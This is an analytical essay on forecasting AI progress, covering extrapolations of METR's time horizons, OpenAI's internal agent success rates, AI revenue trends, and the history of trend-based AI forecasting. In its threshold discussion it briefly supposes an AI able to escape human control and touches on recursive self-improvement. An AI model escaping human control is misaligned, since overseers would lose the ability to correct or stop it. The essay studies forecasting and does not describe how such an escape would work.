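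Ryan Greenblatt first overestimated and then underestimated the pace of progress. At the start of 2025, he thought the horizon could plausibly reach eight hours by about August if companies quickly scaled up training on programming tasks that a computer can check. GPT-5, the best model that August, had a horizon of 2.3 hours. He then forecast slower growth, with the horizon doubling about every 170 days and reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Over the next few models, the horizon grew faster than his new forecast.

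In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Reaching eight hours from GPT-5's 2.3 hours by then required a doubling time of about six months. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at a 50% success rate almost five months early.

Ajeya Cotra made her forecast in January 2026 and reviewed it weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

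The table applies each forecast's growth rate to METR's newer values, so all the predictions for Opus 4.6 use the same tasks. The last row uses the 3.5-month doubling time that *METR Time Horizons* found for the most recent models.

| Forecast | Starting model | Days ahead | Doubling time | Prediction for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 346 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
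| Greenblatt, August 2025 | GPT-5 | 182 | 170 days | 7.5 hours |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 182 | 182 days | 7.1 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 178 days | 7.1 hours |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 3.5 months | 8.6 hours |

All five predictions are below 12 hours, but only METR's is below the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The comparison is clearer for Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR published a lower bound of 16 hours on May 8, 2026. None of the five lines reaches 16 hours by that date.

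### Questions without a clear answer

Some of these forecasts, such as Schrittwieser's "working for a full day," could count as right or wrong depending on how one reads them. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon is only a little over one hour, so someone who expects a reliable worker would say that his forecast had not come true by February.

The type of task matters even more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on March 1, 2026 was between one month and several years for software tasks whose results are easy to check. That is at least 14 times METR's figure for a model released less than a month earlier. By this estimate, AI had already reached the one-month horizon that the METR researcher expected by the end of 2027.

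A question can also stop having a clear answer before its deadline. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, but OpenAI removed the category in April. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks under the same name. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but on closer inspection found the answer ambiguous. Counting such cases as ordinary hits or misses would make a forecaster's record look more precise than it is.

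### Extrapolation compared with judgement

The AI Futures Project's best guess in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. It points to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Kurzweil and Legg each predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

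These cases are weak evidence. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. The other two predictions can't be judged yet. AI Futures compares the predictions with what contemporaries "probably would have said", not with recorded forecasts. All three also depend on the assumption that matching the brain's processing power would be enough for human-level AI, which no trend could show.

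A better test uses cases where extrapolation and judgement gave forecasts of the same quantity. There are only a few:

| Quantity | Trend alone | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2023 | About 95% | Slightly above 70% (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
| GPT-5's time horizon | 3 hours | 2.75 hours (Greenblatt) | 2.3 hours |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | About $20 billion | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |

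The revenue row applies 2024's growth of 3.2 times to the corrected starting figure, which the survey's respondents did not have. For GPT-5, Greenblatt started from o3's 1.5 hours, assumed a doubling every four months, and then lowered the result slightly, partly because of early reports about the model.

Judgement was closer than the trend in two of the three cases, although only slightly for GPT-5. In both, the forecaster had started from the trend and adjusted it. Forecasters who ignored the available data did badly, as the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts and the survey's Cybench forecasts show. The evidence supports AI Futures' claim that trends beat intuition alone, but not the stronger claim that a trend beats an informed person who starts from it.

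Evidence from other fields is more favourable to extrapolation. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws, as described in the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). The forecasts based on the two laws were closer to actual costs, though both sets of forecasts tended to underestimate progress. Experts have also overestimated progress. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

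### Which forecasts get scored

Published forecasts are not a random sample, because people tend to write about trends that seem striking and revisit forecasts that turned out interesting. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that wrongly predicted a slowdown, but because these were chosen for being wrong, they can't show how often such forecasts are right.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines adds another bias. When a quantity is rising, a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong early, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Early reviews therefore make forecasters look more cautious than their full record will. Cotra reviewed her time-horizon forecast ten months early and ten other forecasts five months early. Greenblatt's eight-hour scenario is one of the few overestimates here, and he couldn't tell it was too high until August 2025.

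The five time-horizon forecasts also depend on the same few measurements. If METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is too high, all five look less accurate than they were. They are closer to one test of extrapolation during one period of unusually fast progress than to five separate tests.

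## From a line on a graph to events in the world

A fitted line gives the date on which a measure should reach a chosen value. To forecast an event, the forecaster also needs a threshold, the value at which the event is supposed to happen, and the data rarely include one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, for example, forecasts when AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon and then makes what it calls a guess about how long a horizon such an AI would need.

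A bad guess at the required horizon shifts the date less than one might expect, because the horizon grows exponentially. Suppose the required horizon could be anywhere from one working month (167 hours) to ten working years (about 20,000 hours). This 120-fold range is 6.9 doublings, so the two ends are 28 months apart at four months per doubling and four years apart at seven.

### Where the threshold lies

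This calculation works only if the forecaster can put bounds on the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone can do so for the events that matter most. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that a steady line often continues for another year or two, but object that nobody knows what will happen when it reaches a given height. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Nobody can work out from a model's perplexity how well it will play chess, so developers have to build the model and see. They say the same is true of the level at which an AI could kill everyone.

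Yudkowsky repeated the point when OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November 2026. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. OpenAI named a range in which it expects further "transformative capabilities", but the phrase is too vague for anyone to check the prediction.

The objection is strongest for perplexity and the ECI, whose units have no meaning outside the scale. It is weaker for the time horizon, because we can at least argue about whether a programmer's job requires month-long or year-long tasks, and the answer puts some bounds on the date. But we have no similar argument about which horizon would make an AI able to escape human control.

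Developers can also set a threshold in advance, but they then have to recognise when they have crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed that threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't confirm this, even though the threshold is written down, because Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence.

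### Tasks that AI can't do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) has nearly the opposite worry, that extrapolation underestimates AI's future impact. He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But it gives little information about tasks AI can't do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from those.

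One of his examples is a table that Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include answering questions, understanding written text, generating images, programming or mathematics, the abilities that people found most striking by 2025.

Another is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

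- Language models could take over about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, and automating 23% of those would be worth the cost. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- Automation saves 30% of the labour cost of a task, and labour is half of the total cost, so the task becomes 15% cheaper.
- A 15% lower cost means 17.6% more output for the same money, and 17.6% of 4.6% is 0.8%.

The result depends mostly on the first step, which holds AI's abilities fixed for a decade. If AI could do 80% of tasks and all of them were worth automating, the same formula would give 14%.

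These are good examples of underestimating AI, but they are not strictly extrapolations. Ng's table covered a single point in time, and Acemoglu's calculation contains no trend in capability. Erdil's one clear case of extrapolation is Robin Hanson, an economist who in 2012 asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human abilities over the previous 20 years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. A line fitted to METR's horizons does better on this point because it predicts that models will finish tasks longer than any they can finish now, though it can't predict a new kind of ability.

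Erdil is also right that scores near zero are a poor guide to future progress. In March 2025 he wrote that there were no good benchmarks for remote work, and that extending a straight line through scores on one might put success decades away. By November 2026 such a benchmark existed, the Remote Labor Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on it, far from zero.

For tasks that AI can't do, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain. The brain runs on roughly 10^15 operations per second and learns from about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. AI developers already have that much compute, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, a bound that Erdil takes from the laws of thermodynamics. Developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. He treats every order of magnitude between what they have used and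 10^45 as equally likely to be the amount needed. If developers' cumulative compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives them a 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil rounds this to 20%, halves it because the model may be wrong, and then argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly above 10%.

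This is also a threshold forecast, and its threshold is even less certain than AI Futures' guess. If 10^35 operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give a chance of 33 to 60%. Erdil's method can give some information about abilities that have no data yet, but only with a very wide margin of error.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Both objections are about construct validity, which is how well a score captures what it is supposed to measure. METR raised this problem when it introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), noting that the models of the time couldn't reliably work as a remote executive assistant and that the link between their rapid progress and real-world impact was unclear. Witkin's criticism of METR's tasks is a stronger version of the same complaint.

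The best way to settle this is to compare benchmark results with results on real work, and AI companies have begun to publish the data. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
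|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) says that success in these figures means the agent finished without human intervention. Both the success rates and the human times are estimates. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the increase doesn't measure model improvement alone.

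A change in the mix of tasks could by itself double the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks make up 15% of the total, the overall rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 56%, the rate is 46%. A changing mix can also lower the rate, because people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports signs of this move to harder work among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026. The OpenAI figures compare tasks of similar length, which removes part of the effect of a changing mix, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

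Agents' success rates differ more between types of work than they changed over time. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

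A single time horizon hides these differences. A forecast that agents will soon manage eight-hour tasks could come true for monitoring long before it comes true for inference code. The forecast may also cover only some of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in OpenAI's data up to August.

Anthropic's figures sound similar to OpenAI's but can't extend OpenAI's series, because the two companies measure different sets of work. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the 26% is a share of all work, weighted by human working time. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. OpenAI's rates cover only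 the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares two horizons, both at 80% success.

The first horizon comes from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, so a model five points above it should reach about eight hours. The second horizon is the length of task at which agents inside a company succeed 80% of the time. Google published data like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. The last column below shows Naam's internal figures multiplied by his ratios.

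| Company | Internal 80% horizon | Naam's ratio | Horizon implied by the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, adjusted | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because agents sometimes fail for reasons outside their control, such as when a researcher sets an ambiguous or impossible task or a tool breaks. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer to the benchmarks, but the gap remains large.

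Part of the gap may come from measuring task length by different people's working times. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and specialists might be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed. If a task takes the researchers 16 minutes and would take METR's programmers 160, an agent that completes it has a horizon of 16 minutes on one scale and 160 on the other, with no difference in ability. This would explain at most a factor of 10, leaving a factor of about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. Messy tasks are a plausible cause of the remaining gap. METR can score its tasks automatically, while real work often has unclear goals and depends on other people's code.

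Naam's comparison is strong evidence that we can't judge what AI can do at work today from METR's chart. Whether it also undermines forecasts depends on how the gap changes over time.

### A delay or a slower trend

If real work lags behind the benchmarks by a constant factor *g*, its horizon follows the same trend at a later date:

delay = doubling time × log₂ *g*

iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should double every 3.7 months. A gap of 33 then means a delay of 18 months, and a gap of 41 means 20 months. OpenAI's agents would reach 80% success on nine-hour tasks in about April 2028, instead of having done so already. Even a 100-fold gap would add only about two years.

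A growing gap is more serious because the delay keeps getting longer. It wouldn't disprove the benchmark trend, but forecasters couldn't apply the benchmark's doubling time to real work. Naam believes this is happening. He writes that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's two success rates for each month allow a rough check. The table is based on METR's type of success curve, drawn through the two rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). It doesn't include Naam's adjustment.

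| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data support very different conclusions depending on the success rate used. At 50%, progress on real work is only a little slower than on the benchmarks, but at 80% it has almost stalled and the gap is growing quickly. This is because success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

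The 80% result is very fragile, because 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks in either range. If agents had done slightly worse in October, succeeding at 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and progress would have looked much faster. The 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months. Naam's claim also covers only four months, during which researchers may have started delegating harder tasks. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

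I think there is good evidence that the gap is large but only weak evidence that it is growing. Whether it grows matters a great deal for long forecasts. If the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents keeps doubling every five months, it will reach one working month in about May 2029, two years later than the forecast based on benchmark figures. If their 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it won't reach one working month until about 2041.

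### Reliability and judgement

The psychologist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded in May 2026 to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours. He argued that reliability is the central problem of generative AI, and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it.

The size of the problem depends on the required success rate. If Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. If the 50% horizon is longer and the 80% horizon is still four hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is even shorter. These estimates are rough, since a few faulty short tasks could change them completely. Errors also accumulate over a long project. An agent that must complete ten tasks in a row without help finishes 0.1% of projects if it succeeds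 at 50% of tasks, 11% if it succeeds at 80%, and 90% if it succeeds at 99%.

A 50% success rate can still be useful when someone checks the work. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected human time is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*, so delegating saves time whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*t*. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if checking takes less than 83 minutes.

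OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents useful under these conditions. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said, hypothetically, that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. But TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of what agents can do under supervision, but a misleading measure of whether they can replace workers.

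Marcus also pointed out that METR's graph covers only software tasks. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which suggests that progress extends beyond software, but it is a later model, so its score doesn't settle his guess about Mythos.

Tasks that require judgement are harder to score, and progress on tasks that a program can check may not carry over to them. Kinniment and colleagues included tests of judgement in METR's November update, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the results from an MIT Technology Review article. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments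 to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Models show signs of improvement. Some newer ones, including Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to METR. OpenAI's researchers describe a similar change. The Rundown AI reports that those interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement.

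None of this gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" show which grade is higher but not by how much, so forecasters can't calculate a slope. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this defect, because none has steps of equal size. Forecasters can at least check whether test scores keep rising steadily, which they can't do with verbal grades a year apart. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

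### Revenue as a share of world output

Revenue avoids some of these problems. Customers pay for work that benchmarks don't cover, and dollars have a clear meaning. The threshold is also easier to interpret. If AI companies' revenue equaled half of the world's output, AI would plainly have transformed the economy.

AI Futures made this calculation in December 2025, starting from revenue of about $20 billion a year. Multiplying by 4.1 each year, it reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The table repeats the calculation with the $30.4 billion in combined annualized revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached by the end of 2025. It keeps world output fixed at $117 trillion because normal economic growth would delay the dates by only a few months.

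| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | 1% of world output | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | Growth in 2024 | February 2029 | February 2031 | July 2032 |
| 4.1 times | AI Futures | August 2028 | March 2030 | May 2031 |
| 4.75 times | Growth in 2025 | May 2028 | October 2029 | November 2030 |

The last row extends a single year of growth, and the result is absurd. Three companies' combined revenue would equal half of world output in November 2030 and all of it about five months later. A year after that, it would be almost five times world output.

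Marcus calls this kind of reasoning the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby that doubles in weight in its first months and is expected to keep doubling until college. He was criticizing a forecast that Anthropic would earn $2 trillion in 2030. That forecast is less extreme than it sounds, because reaching $2 trillion from $30 billion in four years requires growth of 2.9 times a year, less than half the 6.7 times that Anthropic averaged over the previous three years. Two trillion dollars would also be under 2% of world output. Marcus is right that the growth must end, but it could continue until Anthropic reaches the forecast amount.

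The threshold is also somewhat unclear because world output counts the value added at each stage of production, while revenue counts sales. If a software company buys $60 of AI services and sells its product for $100, total sales are $160 but output is $100. Falling prices can also hold revenue down even as people use AI more. AI Futures itself says it is unclear what level of revenue would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

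AI Futures still gives the trend some weight. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but AI might keep growing for longer because in principle it could do every kind of work. The revenue data can't confirm this causal argument, but they do show that customers kept finding uses for AI while its success rates on long tasks were still low. This is evidence against the view that benchmark gains have no practical value.

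The first column of dates is the most useful because its three dates fall within nine months of each other and are soon enough to check. If the three companies' combined revenue hasn't reached about $1.2 trillion a year by February 2029, growth since 2025 will have averaged less than the 2024 rate. Forecasters would then know years in advance that the dates for 10% and 50% were too early.

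## Why few people made such analyses

Forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue or time horizons are now common, but between 2015 and 2020 several researchers complained that almost nobody made such forecasts. Explanations offered since then include poor data and a lack of academic reward.

### Who said the work was missing

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, wrote in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) that there was not yet a robust literature evaluating the state of the art in AI, "let alone extrapolating it". Researchers tested individual systems without asking how scores changed over time, and most forecasters asked only when AI would reach human level. He noted that forecasters of other technologies already extrapolated measured trends with some success. In January 2017 he still called the literature on AI forecasting "pretty sparse".

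In 2017, most complaints were about data. EFF said there was no good single place to find the best results, and Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* added that even experts had a hard time tracking progress across the field. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that few people had tried to model AI progress, and that *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the leading journal on forecasting technology, had published few broad studies of AI forecasting.

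The claim that such analyses are rare was largely true until about 2020, but it is now out of date. None of these complaints dates from 2021 to 2024, when Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contests and David Owen's study of benchmark scores provided some of what had been missing. In December 2025, Epoch AI made a much narrower complaint, that ways of joining different benchmarks "remain largely untested". In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated trend extrapolation as one of four main quantitative methods for forecasting AGI, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute.

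### The early exceptions

The best-known early extrapolations, by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, were about computing power and used no AI test results.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did use test results. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The extended line showed a program overtaking the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues count as a correct forecast. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, though winning one six-game match is weaker evidence than holding a higher rating.

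Robin Hanson extrapolated from opinions rather than measurements. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, at least in the area he knew best. At a constant pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that most of the researchers he asked also put their subfield's progress below 10%.

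The answer depends heavily on who is asked. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the same calculation gives 36 years using all the answers to a larger survey from 2016, but 142 years using only those from respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. Two thirds of those surveyed in 2016 also said that progress was accelerating, whereas the calculation assumes a constant pace.

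Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) measured past rates of improvement. According to Brundage, she found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. His 2015 paper listed what a model of AI progress should include, such as hardware and human effort, but didn't fit a curve to any data.

He did so the following spring, with scores on several dozen Atari video games. On this scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a professional human tester. Brundage drew one straight line and one exponential curve through the best scores to date, and later checked the results:

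| Forecast made | Quantity | Range | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Best median score, end of 2016 | 190–250% | None given | Near the top of the range |
| January 2017 | Best median score, end of 2017 | 300–500% | 80% | Correct |
| January 2017 | Best median score, end of 2017 | 400–500% | 60% | Correct |
| January 2017 | Best mean score, end of 2017 | 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Correct |

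The three forecasts for 2017 concern the same games, so they are closer to one success than to three. Brundage also added a caveat about how much computing power the best results had used. He was wrong about one hard game, Montezuma's Revenge, for which he had given a 70% chance of clearly superhuman play by the end of 2017. As with other benchmarks, the average over many tasks was easier to predict than the result on any one task.

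Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) covered far more areas, from chess and Go to speech recognition and translation, but gave no dated forecasts. She first concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing because she had plotted raw accuracy, which has to level off near 100%. She corrected this using the logarithm of the error rate, by which progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line, apart from a jump in 2012.

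EFF's notebook also drew on Constantin's data and on a collection by Brundage and Jack Clark. Eckersley and Nasser wanted to learn what the data implied about AI's effects, but wrote that they were starting by gathering it. Data Skeptic recommended the notebook for forecasting but made no forecast itself. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues named several extrapolations of trends in chess ratings, training compute, investment and algorithmic efficiency, but mentioned EFF's notebook only as a collection of data. They may have missed someone who extended its series, but the notebook clearly didn't become a standard source for forecasts.

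Also in 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models. Like Owen later, he related the scores to scale instead of the date, so his results alone did not predict when models would reach a given score.

### A comparable series with a readable unit

The most common explanation is that benchmark series were too short and scores on different benchmarks weren't comparable. If so, people should have started extrapolating soon after a long, comparable series appeared. METR's graph of time horizons, published in March 2025, is the best test of this explanation.

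METR built its time-horizon graph to track AI progress for longer than a single benchmark usually allows. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Rein says the team was "trying to have a Y-axis". Within a year of the graph's release, Ryan Greenblatt, Julian Schrittwieser and Ajeya Cotra had published forecasts of the time horizon, and Ge and colleagues had fitted a rival curve. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a podcast episode that calls METR's graph "the most important graph in AI right now".

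The earlier exceptions also fit this explanation. Russell and Norvig had 30 years of chess ratings on one scale, and Brundage had scores for many programs on the same set of games.

But forecasters could have built comparable series sooner. The yearly ImageNet contest had produced image recognition scores since 2010, and item response models were already common in educational testing. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to a study of research priorities, and 12 of them rated methods from 1 to 5. The two who rated item response theory gave it 4.5 on average for feasibility and 3 for importance. Five rated "aggregating into metrics for human comparison", which is close to METR's measure, and gave it 4.2 on average for importance and 3.6 for feasibility. Very few experts rated either method, but their answers show that some experts knew of both ideas five years before anyone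 made either into a widely used series.

Few people made such analyses probably because the data took a lot of work to collect. METR had to write tasks, pay people to attempt them, and test models going back to GPT-2, while fitting a line to the results took only a few minutes.

A second explanation is that most scores lack a meaningful unit. The successful series all compared machines with humans. Chess programs had ratings to compare with Kasparov's, Atari scores were percentages of a human tester's, and METR's horizons are in human working time. Researchers instead scored translation with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference text. Constantin found that a new Google system scored 0.404 for English to French and 0.263 for English to German in 2016. Systems from 2012 had scores in a similar range, though for other languages. Yet human judges rated the new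 translations 60 to 87% better, so it was hard to say what a line through BLEU scores would have predicted.

Comparing METR's graph with the ECI, which covers more models but has arbitrary units, could help separate the two explanations. If comparability were enough, forecasters should use the ECI just as much. However, METR's graph came first, so its greater fame could be due to its head start. The unit may not even need to be sound. Marcus argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025 that METR's vertical axis hardly made sense, but this did little to stop people from using it. Popularity seems to depend on whether readers feel they understand the number.

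Public interest in AI had also grown enormously by 2025, so METR's graph reached a far larger audience than Brundage's Atari chart could have. Some forecasts would have appeared without the graph. One example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research. Its authors replied that their predictions were not mainly based on METR's report, though many readers had assumed they came from METR's trend. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* includes a correction acknowledging this reply. The graph's timing supports the data explanations, but one case can't show how much of the increase the graph caused.

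### Neglected datasets and academic credit

Abandoned datasets were probably not the main problem, because forecasters did not make heavy use of the ones that stayed current. Papers with Code collected record scores until July 2025, but the trend that changed practice came from METR's new measurements. Gaps in the data haven't stopped people either, since forecasters extend METR's published list even though it omits some leading models. EFF's decision to stop updating its notebook also can't explain why people made so little use of it in 2017 and 2018, when the data were still current.

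Old forecasts are hard to check because the datasets were poorly maintained. A forecaster who extrapolated one of EFF's series in 2017 would have had to collect later scores from individual papers, and might have found that researchers had switched to another benchmark.

Another suggested reason is that academics get little credit for extrapolating from someone else's data. If so, extrapolations should appear mainly outside academic journals, and they do. Sarma and colleagues found most of the forecasting literature on blogs, discussion forums, prediction platforms and research organizations' websites. METR and Epoch AI, which produce much of the data and many of the trend lines, are nonprofits whose staff don't depend on journal articles for promotion.

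The same pattern would appear if authors wanted to publish quickly, because a forecast of next year's scores loses much of its value during a long peer review. Academic journals also published Farmer and Lafond's study of 53 technologies and Nagy and colleagues' comparison of six forecasting rules, so extrapolation can earn credit when the data are extensive and someone tests the method. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributed the lack of AI studies in the leading journal to AI's many applications and the difficulty of measuring general progress, which make AI harder to model than other technologies. Nobody seems to have collected direct evidence that a lack of credit deterred researchers, such as rejected papers or cases of researchers avoiding the topic for the sake of their careers.

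### Breakthroughs, surveys and structural models

Some people expect breakthroughs to determine the course of AI, which would make past trends a poor guide. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, seemed to support this view in early 2016. After it beat the professional player Fan Hui, the president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage examined whether it was a jump in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. According to Constantin's summary, he argued that AlphaGo was not much of a surprise given the increases in hardware, data and effort.

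Constantin's charts gave some support to both sides. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had produced sudden jumps in image and speech recognition, while progress in chess and language had continued at about its earlier pace. She speculated that deep learning might work better on images and sound than on symbols. Within a few years, language models based on deep learning had become the most important systems in the field, which neither her charts nor a list of past breakthroughs had suggested.

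Reasoning models changed the pace of progress after 2024, and forecasters responded by fitting steeper lines. This suggests that belief in breakthroughs wasn't what had kept people from extrapolating, because a new breakthrough would then have discouraged them again. The six experts who rated extrapolation in the 2020 study also took it seriously, giving it an average of 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, compared with 3.64 and 3.88 for all methods. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues had chosen most participants for their experience in economics or forecasting, so AI researchers may have been more sceptical.

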